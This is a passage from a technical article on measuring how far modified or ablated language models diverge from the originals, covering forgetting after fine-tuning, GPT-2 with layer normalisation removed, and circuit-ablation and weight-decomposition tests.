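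Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives four answers 40, 20, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and the first two are right. Keeping only the right answers in their existing proportions produces 67 and 33 per cent, which is 0.51 nats from the original by KL(modified||original). This is the closest distribution that gives only right answers. Training on a supervised data set that contains only the second answer would move the model 1.61 nats away, with the same accuracy. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a common kind of reinforcement learning ends at the closest distribution that is always right, even without a KL penalty.

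To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a small network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones, so any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. They then measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. For each measure, the table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained.

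| Measure of change, on the new task unless noted | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(original\|\|modified) | 96% |
| KL(modified\|\|original) | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Distance between activations | 52–55% |
| Distance between weights (three versions) | 34–58% |

This supports comparing predictions instead of weights, at least for this purpose. Shenfeld and colleagues also showed that the result is more than a correlation. They worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence, then trained the network on them with ordinary supervised learning. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In language models, the relationship between divergence and forgetting was weaker, and the fitted curve explained 71 per cent of the variation. The researchers attribute the remainder to noise in their estimates, and they don't yet know why a larger divergence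 on one task should damage others.

Other experiments also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic puzzles. Supervised fine-tuning gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzles and lost 36.4 on other tasks, while reinforcement learning gained 60.4 and lost nothing. In their experiments, however, forgetting was not always linked to KL divergence from the starting model.

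They also found that removing the KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. This may be because their β was only 0.05. With a penalty that small, the ideal result is nearly the fully successful distribution closest to the original model, which is where Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem says training should end up without the penalty. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that the standard penalty had only a modest effect. It points out that the penalty limits how far the model moves overall but can't favour whichever of two equally rewarded answers preserves more of the model's earlier behaviour.

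The disagreement probably arises partly from the choice of text on which KL is measured. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on the new task because nobody can list everything a language model could do before training on that task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on KL in contexts from the old task. A KL penalty on the new task's data can guarantee the same protection only if that data is similar enough to the old task's. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) accordingly measures KL on the tasks whose retention it tests.

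A rise in divergence on the training text is therefore a useful warning sign, but a low divergence there does not guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence per token grew, although the mathematics training was not meant to affect either. Anyone who fine-tunes a copy in order to study the original should measure the divergence on general text as well as on the training text.

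## Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to work without layer normalisation so that it would be easier to interpret, and the case is well documented. They trained it on next-token loss, not KL divergence from the original, but they also trained a control copy for each model size and measured several changes inside the network.

### Why the normalisation gets in the way

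Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream each time a sublayer reads it, and once more before the model computes its logits. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with two sublayers each, which makes 25 normalisations. Each one transforms a vector x as follows:

LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries and σ is their standard deviation, while γ and β are lists of learned numbers that stay fixed after training. A researcher can merge everything except the division by σ into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing the model's output. The division can't be merged this way because σ varies from token to token.

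Suppose two components write (3, −3) and (1, −1) to a residual stream with only two entries. Their sum is (4, −4), which has a standard deviation of 4 and so normalises to (1, −1). Removing the second component leaves (3, −3), which also normalises to (1, −1). Removing the first leaves (1, −1), which is already normalised. Removing either component alone therefore doesn't change the normalised vector, even though the two together produce all of it.

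Direct logit attribution, a common way to measure how much a component contributes to a prediction, avoids this problem by treating σ as fixed. It divides each contribution by the full stream's σ, which attributes three quarters of the output to the first component and one quarter to the second. These shares sum to the whole output, but they don't predict how the output changes when a researcher removes a component.

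Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, gives two further reasons to remove the normalisation. Every component affects σ, and σ affects everything that later reads the stream, so it is hard to isolate one path through the network. The normalisation might also do some important computation that nobody understands.

### Replacing it one layer at a time

Heimersheim replaced σ with a constant, its average over some ordinary text. This seemed feasible because σ varies little between tokens, except at the first position and at the markers that separate documents, where it is far larger. But making this change to all 25 normalisations at once broke the model, and its loss either stayed far above 20 nats or became NaN.

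Heimersheim therefore switched the normalisations one by one while fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's unreleased training data. He began with those before the feed-forward sublayers. He then switched those that feed the attention queries and keys (which determine which positions a head attends to), those that feed the values (which determine what it copies from those positions), and lastly the final normalisation. The first position and the document markers had their own constant until near the end. Heimersheim reports in his blog post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* that the loss jumped from 3.0 to about 3.5 or more after each switch and recovered within 10 to 100 training steps.

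Heimersheim's best copy without layer normalisation reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 3.095 for the original and 2.966 for a control that he fine-tuned in the same way with its normalisation intact. On the Pile, the losses were 2.900, 2.856 and 2.850, respectively. He estimated that a gap of 0.05 nats is roughly the difference between a model with 117 million weights and one with 93 million.

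Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion weights. Constants calculated in advance become outdated as fine-tuning changes the stream, so they recalculated the average σ during training and froze it only at the moment of each switch. They also added an auxiliary loss:

auxiliary loss = λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the scale of each token's vector at the final normalisation, σ̂ is the average scale of ordinary tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes all tokens towards the same scale, so that one constant works for all of them. For GPT-2 Small, the first switch came at step 20 and the last at step 104, and training continued until step 300. This took about 157 million tokens, a third of what Heimersheim had used. The procedure remained unstable, especially for the two largest models, where training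 runs sometimes failed and the settings needed a lot of tuning.

### What the losses show

The table gives losses in nats per token. The filtered Pile leaves out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as tabs.

| GPT-2 size | OpenWebText: original | Control | Without normalisation | Filtered Pile: original | Control | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
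| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, every modified model has a lower loss than its original, but the controls improved even more, so the gain came from the extra training. A lower loss doesn't make a copy closer to the original. The small control, for example, has a loss 0.088 nats lower than the original's.

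On the filtered Pile, the modified models had a higher loss than the originals, partly because of the fine-tuning. GPT-2 Large's loss rose by 0.081 nats and its control's by 0.073, so fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the rise. For GPT-2 Small, it accounts for only a quarter. Training for longer didn't close the gap between the modified models and their controls, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation gives a small but lasting benefit.

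### Which analyses improved

Removing layer normalisation made direct logit attribution exact. Baroni and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small, measured by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating σ. On 1,000 texts from the filtered Pile, the average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect in the original model, 58 per cent in the control and zero in the modified model. The error in the modified model had to be zero because the method's only approximation is to treat σ as fixed, and in that model it is fixed.

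This is convenient, but it doesn't make the method more accurate on the original GPT-2. A researcher can already get one head's exact direct effect in the original by recalculating σ. The modified model's advantage is that the effects of all its components add up to the total. That doesn't show whether each head has the same effect in both models, which the researchers could check by comparing the exact effects.

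On 480 prompts like "Tom handed the keys to", attribution patching was no more accurate in the modified model than in the control, although the team had also expected it to improve. This fast method uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in activations from another prompt, which assumes that the output changes linearly with the activations. Interpretability researchers had suspected that normalisation caused much of the method's error. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

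This negative result is probably also informative about the original GPT-2. All three versions gave similar estimates, so the errors most likely come from something they share, such as the softmax in attention or the feed-forward sublayers. Fine-tuning could have made those parts less linear while the normalisation was being removed, but nothing in the results suggests that it did.

### Neurons that lost their effect

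The clearest internal change is in confidence neurons, which are neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer that write long vectors to the residual stream in directions that hardly affect which token the model prefers. These vectors increase σ in the final normalisation, which shrinks every logit by the same factor and flattens the distribution. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising σ by 25 per cent changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12.

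Confidence neurons can't work this way in a model with a fixed scale. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out they are) by more than 3 per cent and changed the loss by about 0.1 per cent. It had no measurable effect in the modified model. The effect in the control was weaker than in the original, so fine-tuning alone had reduced these neurons' influence.

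Yet the researchers found the same neurons in all three versions when they searched the weights for neurons with large output weights and a nearly uniform effect on the logits. Anyone who catalogued the modified model's neurons from their weights would therefore label these as confidence neurons, even though they no longer regulate confidence.

A KL measurement would have shown that something changed when these neurons were lost, but the divergence could have been so small that most researchers would dismiss it. By the quadratic rule, rescaling all the logits to change the entropy by ΔH causes a divergence of about ΔH²/(2V), where V is the variance of the model's log-probabilities under its own distribution. No other small change with the same effect on entropy causes a lower divergence. Three per cent of GPT-2 Medium's entropy is about 0.09 nats. If V is 4, an assumed value, the divergence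 could be as low as 0.001 nats, about the same as 8-bit storage causes.

### Overconfidence

The modified models also tend to be overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 nats to 2.53, which is like choosing among 13 equally likely tokens instead of 17. The calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from removing the normalisation. GPT-2 XL's entropy was 2.396 nats in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 in the modified model, so the control was the most confident of the three. The modified model was still slightly worse calibrated, with an error of 0.025 against 0.022 for the other two.

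Disabled confidence neurons explain at most part of the problem. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to match the modified model's, but its loss was still about 0.06 nats lower. They take this to mean that the overconfidence has more complex causes. The result seems to fit a narrower reading better, in which the disabled neurons could account for the modified model's lower entropy at that size, but not for its higher loss.

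Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) offer another explanation in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. With the final normalisation in place, making the last vector longer doesn't change the logits, so it can't lower the loss. Without the normalisation, whenever the right token already has the highest logit, the model can lower its loss on that token by scaling up all the logits. Kanavalau and colleagues call this "logit chasing", and saw the logits grow rapidly when they removed the final normalisation from small models without adding a substitute. Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss doesn't fully prevent logit chasing, because its target is the current average scale, which can drift upwards.

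That explains what normalisation prevents, but only partly explains why the copies end up overconfident. Larger logits also raise the loss when the model is wrong, and for a well-calibrated model the two effects cancel on average. In slides for an April 2026 conference, Baroni and colleagues still listed the cause as an open question.

The overconfidence would show up more clearly in the KL divergence than the disabled neurons would. With the same assumed V of 4, a fall of 0.33 nats in entropy implies a divergence of at least about 0.014 nats, which is within the range for 4-bit storage. But random noise in the logits could produce the same divergence while leaving the average confidence almost unchanged, so a researcher who cares about calibration has to measure entropy or calibration separately.

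### The first token

In a normal GPT-2, the vector at the first position grows extremely long. In GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. In the modified model, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout, similar to the vectors at other positions. The control behaves like the original in this respect, so the change comes from removing layer normalisation and not from fine-tuning in general. The change also appeared in runs without the auxiliary loss. It probably happens because a fixed scale no longer shrinks an oversized vector before the next sublayer, so the model has to stop producing one.

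Attention changed less. Many heads in language models direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell from 55.3 per cent in the original GPT-2 Medium to 45.3 per cent in the modified model. Most of these sinks remained when the long vector disappeared, so the models evidently have another way to single out the first position.

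KL divergence does not directly measure changes in vector length. If someone halved everything that GPT-2's components write to the residual stream, every vector and every σ would halve too. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that GPT-2 adds to avoid dividing by zero, the predictions would be the same, so the divergence would be zero despite a large change in the activations. The measured divergence would include any effect of the shift in attention on the predictions, but the total would not show which heads were responsible.

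### Three samples with enormous losses

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without layer normalisation had a mean loss of 130 nats, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the high mean to three of the 10,000 texts. One is an American court ruling in which a page break follows a line break, and the other two contain program code with tabs. The fine-tuning text had none of these tokens or combinations.

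The first unusual token had a loss of a little over 50 nats in two of the texts and about 400 in the third. Losses later in each text reached hundreds of thousands of nats per token, and up to 5 million. For the mean over 10,000 texts to be 130, those three must average more than 400,000 nats per token. No model with a final normalisation could produce losses this large, because the vector that determines the logits always has about the same length before the learned rescaling. Without that normalisation, an error that makes the vector grow also makes the logits grow.

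KL(p||q), with the original model as p, would almost certainly be enormous on these texts, because the modified model gives almost no probability to tokens that are plausible under the original. The mean over the whole set would probably be around 100 nats, so the problem would be obvious. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would hide it, because that measure can't exceed 0.69 nats at any position, and three texts in 10,000 could therefore add at most 0.0002 to its mean. The reverse divergence, KL(q||p), would also stay small. If the modified model gave a probability of 1 to a token to which the original gave one chance in a billion, that position would contribute 21 nats, and three whole texts like that would raise the mean by only 0.006. Even with KL(p||q), most of the problem could be hidden by code that replaces very small probabilities with a minimum value, a common precaution against infinities.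 Testing on the filtered Pile would also hide the problem, because it excludes such texts.

Normalisation can be removed without this failure. Kanavalau and colleagues fade out all the chosen normalisations together. They take a weighted average of the normal output and a fixed-scale output, and gradually shift the weight to the fixed-scale output. Their GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.53 on the unfiltered Pile when it kept only the final normalisation, and 2.65 when they removed that too and penalised departures from a fixed target scale instead of a drifting one.

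### Nobody has reported the divergence

None of these studies reports a KL divergence between a modified GPT-2 and the original. Heimersheim compared losses and scores on a test of common-sense sentence completion, Baroni and colleagues added the internal measurements, and Kanavalau and colleagues compared only losses.

The published losses allow a rough estimate of the divergence between the copy without layer normalisation and the control. If the removal adds errors unrelated to those the control already makes, the divergence is about equal to the difference between their losses. On OpenWebText, that gives 0.07 nats for GPT-2 Small and between 0.01 and 0.03 for the larger sizes. The true values could well be higher, since two training runs can produce models with different predictions but almost the same loss. The estimate also doesn't cover the divergence of either copy from the original,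 which includes what the copies learned about OpenWebText during fine-tuning.

Measuring all three distances would take little work, because all the models are public. It would be most useful to measure them on both OpenWebText and more general text, because the modified models' losses change in opposite directions on the two.

A reader of Heimersheim's blog post suggested fine-tuning the modified model to match the original's whole distribution at each token. That would amount to training on KL divergence, which would suit a proxy for the original better than next-token loss does. It might also reduce the overconfidence, since the training would penalise any distribution sharper than the original's. But it wouldn't restore GPT-2's way of regulating its confidence, because the confidence neurons can't work without the final normalisation. The model could only learn another way to reach similar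 probabilities.

How much these differences matter depends on what the model is used for. Heimersheim expected the internals to differ and said he didn't mind, because he wanted a model nearly as good as GPT-2 that was easier to study. In a blog post, Baroni and colleagues describe the new models as "drop-in replacements" for GPT-2 in interpretability work. That claim is too strong for anyone studying confidence, attention to the first token or behaviour on unusual characters, and it is less cautious than their paper, which advises using the models carefully as proxies.

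In 2025 Baroni and colleagues wrote that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version of their paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that these models can perform comparably without it. The narrower wording is right, because the original GPT-2 does use normalisation, at least to regulate its confidence. Heimersheim had also argued that the removal makes it less likely that researchers miss something important when they treat σ as fixed in the original. The 49 per cent error in direct logit attribution casts doubt on this, at least for measurements of single heads.

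### Work beyond the original GPT-2 models

Researchers have yet to show that the method works on a large modern model. Baroni and colleagues started on Pythia but ran out of time. Kanavalau and colleagues tested their version on GPT-2 and on models of up to 30 million weights trained on children's stories. They warn that they haven't tried it on models with the extreme activations seen in modern systems, which a fixed scale may handle badly.

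*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies the idea to a new model of about GPT-2's size, built so that a program can check explanations of its circuits exactly. The model replaces softmax in attention with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. Removing all 25 normalisations over 5,000 training steps raised the loss on OpenWebText by only 0.009 nats, but perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles fell from 57.2 to 52.5, equivalent to a drop in loss of about 0.085 nats. The paper notes that the extra fine-tuning may explain part of this improvement. So the model's predictions on Wikipedia clearly changed, even though its loss on OpenWebText hardly did.

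## Testing circuits and weight decompositions by ablation

An ablated model's weights stay fixed, so it needs no fine-tuned control, unlike the GPT-2 models without layer normalisation. To test whether certain parts of a model carry out a behaviour, a researcher can keep those parts, ablate everything else, and measure the KL divergence from the intact model.

A high divergence means the hypothesis is missing something important, or the replacement activations disturbed the parts that were supposed to keep working. A low divergence supports the hypothesis, but only for the ablation the researcher tried.

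### Cutting one connection at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that works on connections between components. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 such connections at the level of attention heads and feed-forward sublayers.

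One of their test cases was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 completes with a number above 17. ACDC also needs a set of corrupted prompts, similar sentences that give the model no reason to prefer later years. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the activations.
2. Start at the output. Take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with the stored value from a corrupted prompt.
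3. Measure KL(original||cut-down) on the normal prompts. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ since the previous step, cut the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the other incoming connections, then move back to earlier components.

ACDC kept 68 connections for this task. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the result included all five types of component in their circuit.

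The threshold limits only how much the divergence rises at each step. With τ at 0.001 nats, almost 32,000 cuts could in theory raise it by almost 32 nats, so a researcher still has to measure the finished circuit's divergence, preferably on new prompts. The order of the cuts can also change the result, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

Faster methods use gradients to score all the connections at once and keep the highest-scoring ones, which may not join up into a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared one such method with ACDC at equal circuit sizes. In models with more than 160 million weights, the gradient method's circuits kept 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79 to 99 per cent.

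### KL divergence or the difference between two logits

Many circuit studies score the task by logit difference, which for the prompt "Tom handed the keys to" is the logit of "Anna" minus that of "Tom". This isolates the choice between the two names but ignores every other token. Suppose the original model gives "Anna" 60 per cent and "Tom" 2 per cent, and a circuit gives them 6 and 0.2 per cent. The logit difference is 3.4 in both cases, although the circuit usually predicts some other token, and the KL divergence is at least 1.08 nats.

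A search for a high score can also overshoot the original model. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, around a reference value of 3.55. Targeting the reference value doesn't solve the problem, because a component that raises the logit difference looks useful when the value is too low and harmful when it is too high. The result therefore depends on when the algorithm tests the component.

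Conmy and colleagues compared the metrics by how well ACDC recovered circuits that people had found by hand. In the table, 1 is perfect recovery and 0.5 is about chance. The task scores are logit differences or similar measures. In the Docstring task, the model continues the documentation of a Python function.

| Task | KL, resampled activations | Task score, resampled | KL, zeros | Task score, zeros |
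|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Later year | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Choice of name | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

KL divergence did much better on two of the three tasks when ACDC used resampled activations. The researchers call KL divergence the least flawed metric they tried, though they warn that the circuits found by hand probably contain mistakes.

ACDC tended to remove negative heads, which lower the probability of the right name, with either metric. Removing one improves the logit difference, so a search that maximises it discards these heads. Removing one also changes the predictions, which should increase the KL divergence, but with KL divergence ACDC kept these heads only when the threshold was very small. A small threshold also keeps many connections that matter little, so lowering it is not a simple fix.

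A drawback of KL divergence for narrow questions is that it also counts changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task, and a circuit may need extra components just to reproduce those probabilities. If a researcher only wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names, the logit difference measures that choice more directly, provided that the names keep most of their probability.

### Causal scrubbing and the argument over its metric

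ACDC tests which connections matter, but a hypothesis may also be about what a component computes. *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests such hypotheses by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component matters only because it records whether a number in the input is above 3. Its activation for an input of 5 should then be interchangeable with its activation for 8. If the hypothesis is that a component doesn't matter at all, its activation should be replaceable with its activation on any other input. The method makes all the permitted swaps together and checks whether the model's average loss stays the same.

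Average loss can fail to reveal that a hypothesis is false. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) describe a program that adds up a list of numbers ending in 1 or −1, but always returns a total that is 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, they replace that number with the last number from another list.

In half of the cases, the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter, it is 2 lower, which cancels the program's mistake and brings the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, it is 2 higher, and the error becomes 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score even though half of the outputs have changed.

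A reader of the post asked why the test didn't compare the intact and ablated outputs directly, for instance by KL divergence. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would be an improvement but thought that errors might still cancel in an average. They can't cancel in an average of KL divergences, which are never negative. In the earlier two-token example, one copy had the original's loss but a divergence of 0.092 nats. (The adding program returns a plain number, not probabilities, so there one would use the size of the change, which averages 1.)

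Defenders of average loss gave two replies. First, a researcher may want to explain an average, such as a model's good score on a validation set, to predict whether the model will do well elsewhere. An explanation of that score needn't cover every output. Second, a model's outputs contain noise from computations that interfere with each other. An explanation that leaves out this noise will have a positive divergence, although understanding the noise wouldn't help to predict anything. By the same reasoning, a test on full outputs would require researchers to explain what a randomly initialised network does, even though it does nothing of interest.

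The critics answered that a hypothesis is wrong if a change that should be irrelevant under it alters the output. They also doubted that effects that cancel out on one set of texts are always harmless. A rule of thumb that barely helps on the test data might be essential on other data, and a leftover memorised pattern might be harmful there. A researcher who ignored both because they left the average loss unchanged would predict the model's behaviour badly.

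The critics have the stronger argument when the aim is to explain how the original model computes its predictions. The objection about noise is valid, but noise often adds little to the divergence. If each logit contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the ablation replaces it with fresh noise of the same size, the loss stays the same on average and the divergence is at most about 0.01 nats by the quadratic rule, which a researcher can allow for. The noise would have to be about seven times as large to produce a divergence of 0.5 nats, and the researcher would then need to explain why the model's logits were so noisy.

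Neither metric makes a vague hypothesis more specific. A hypothesis has to split a sorting routine into steps to distinguish between algorithms that return the same list. Splitting it adds swaps that preserve the model's output only if the hypothesis describes the right algorithm.

In the same discussion, another commenter asked why the test should make all the permitted swaps at random. If a hypothesis is true, no permitted set of swaps changes the output, so one could instead search for the set that changes it most. Scheurer and colleagues thought this would catch their main examples, but that the worst case would be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

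### A circuit's score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes in an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what to put in their place
- at which token positions to do it
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
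- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same choices.

They then retested the GPT-2 circuit for choosing a name. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when they replaced all other components with their average activations, except at the positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating connections instead of components raised the median score well above 100 per cent. This is worrying because a test on connections at specific positions matches the original hypothesis best. Resampling and ablating at every position each lowered the score. The score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the average activations.

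The result also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 122 per cent, while averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 550 per cent. In the real data, single prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

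KL divergence avoids the division, and differences on separate prompts can't cancel out, but it still depends on what the ablation replaces the removed parts with, as the zero-ablation columns in the ACDC table show.

Miller and colleagues explain why with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Resampling therefore leaves the information intact and makes the connection appear unnecessary, while replacing the activations with zeros removes the information and makes the connection appear essential. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampled activations but checked the result against the circuit implied by zeros, and ACDC scored only 0.68. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit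 implied by resampling as the reference instead, ACDC and two other methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

So the correct circuit depends on the replacement values as well as the prompts. For the names task, setting the ablated activations to zero tests for everything the task requires, including whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Replacing them with average activations from similar prompts leaves that part in place and tests only how the model picks the right name. Both tests are reasonable, but a paper that reports a divergence needs to state which one it used.

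More recent studies often repeat their tests with a second type of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros for its main experiments and repeated them with averages, because zero is an arbitrary value for a component to output. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of attention heads, used averages first and then zeros. With zeros, keeping only a comparison set of heads active preserved much of a Llama model's accuracy, but removing that set did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit. According to the paper, a high score can come from redundant heads or from switching off heads that interfere.

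Besides ablating everything outside the circuit, it is useful to ablate the circuit itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the first test faithfulness and the second completeness. In the faithfulness test, the score should be close to the full model's. In the completeness test, it should be close to the score when everything is ablated. Neither test shows that every part of the circuit is necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20 per cent of the connections in two published circuits hardly affected how well they approximated the model.

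In their work on weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues used average activations to check their circuits because even one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, was much harder to satisfy. They acknowledge that their circuits are far from maximally faithful.

### Splitting the weights into parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's weights into parts instead of grouping its attention heads and sublayers into circuits. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. It learns parts that researchers should be able to ablate in many combinations.

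VPD approximates each weight matrix by a sum of rank-one parts, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. The parts and a remainder add up exactly to the original weights.

A second neural network reads the original model's activations and gives every part an importance value g between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the part there. A value of 0 means that a researcher should be able to remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the prediction. The remainder always has a value of 0. VPD then multiplies each part by a mask:

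mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the part stays. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.4, anything from 0.4 to 1. The masked parts add up to a new set of weights for each token, and the KL divergence compares the resulting predictions with the original model's.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

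- the KL divergence when r is random
- the KL divergence when an adversary, an optimiser that follows the gradient uphill, chooses r to do as much damage as possible
- a penalty on the importance values, so that few parts count as necessary for any token
- an extra penalty on parts that are often important, which discourages one part from doing two unrelated jobs
- the squared size of the remainder

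Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer, 67-million-weight language model they had trained. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at a given token.

| Parts switched on | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
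| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The loss under random masks corresponds to 27 per cent of the original's pretraining compute. It is lower than the loss with only the important parts because random masks, on average, leave the other parts half on. The researchers could easily have made the loss with only the important parts almost perfect by training on it, but they chose not to, because a decomposition can do well on that test without capturing how the model works.

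The adversarial masks did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues optimized them from scratch on 128 texts of 512 tokens, varying the number of steps.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would be at most 10.8 nats from the original. At 160 steps and beyond, the masked model is therefore much worse than random guessing, even though the adversary can remove only parts that are unnecessary according to the decomposition.

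### Why one ablation is weak evidence

Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 50 per cent each. One part of its weights raises the first token's logit by 3, and another lowers it by 3. Removing both parts leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the divergence is zero and both would seem unnecessary in a test that ablates them together. Removing only one changes the probabilities to about 95 and 5 per cent, which gives a divergence of 0.86 nats. With random masks, the average divergence is about 0.17 nats.

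The original model uses both parts, but ablating them together doesn't reveal this because their effects cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues would count both as important, since they treat a part as unimportant only if removing it is harmless whatever happens to the other unimportant parts.

They also describe an extreme way to cheat a test that keeps only the important parts. For each training text, someone invents a part that reproduces the original model's predictions on that text and marks it as important only there. One more part makes them all sum to the original weights. The divergence is then zero on every training text, but the parts are a lookup table of inputs and outputs and don't describe how the model works. Masks that switch on some of the parts marked unimportant reveal the cheat, because these parts would interfere with each other.

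Explanations should also hold when combined. If one set of parts explains a prediction about brackets and another explains one about pronouns, the model should still make both predictions with both sets switched on. A decomposition can pass a test of each set alone without meeting this requirement.

Transcoders show the problem in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues trained them on the KL divergence of the final output, as others had done with end-to-end SAEs, and replaced all four feed-forward sublayers of the same small model. Transcoders that received only the original model's activations during training raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when tested the same way, but by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when each one received activations containing the errors of earlier replacements. Those trained with such errors raised it by as little as 0.32 nats when tested with them, but by 1.6 to 2.2 nats when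 tested with the original activations.

This is probably because the transcoders had learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors instead of learning what each sublayer does. VPD added 0.32 to 0.42 nats in every version of the test. A steadier result was to be expected, because its training had covered a much wider range of masks. VPD did worse than the best transcoders in the conditions they were trained for.

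### Why not demand complete robustness?

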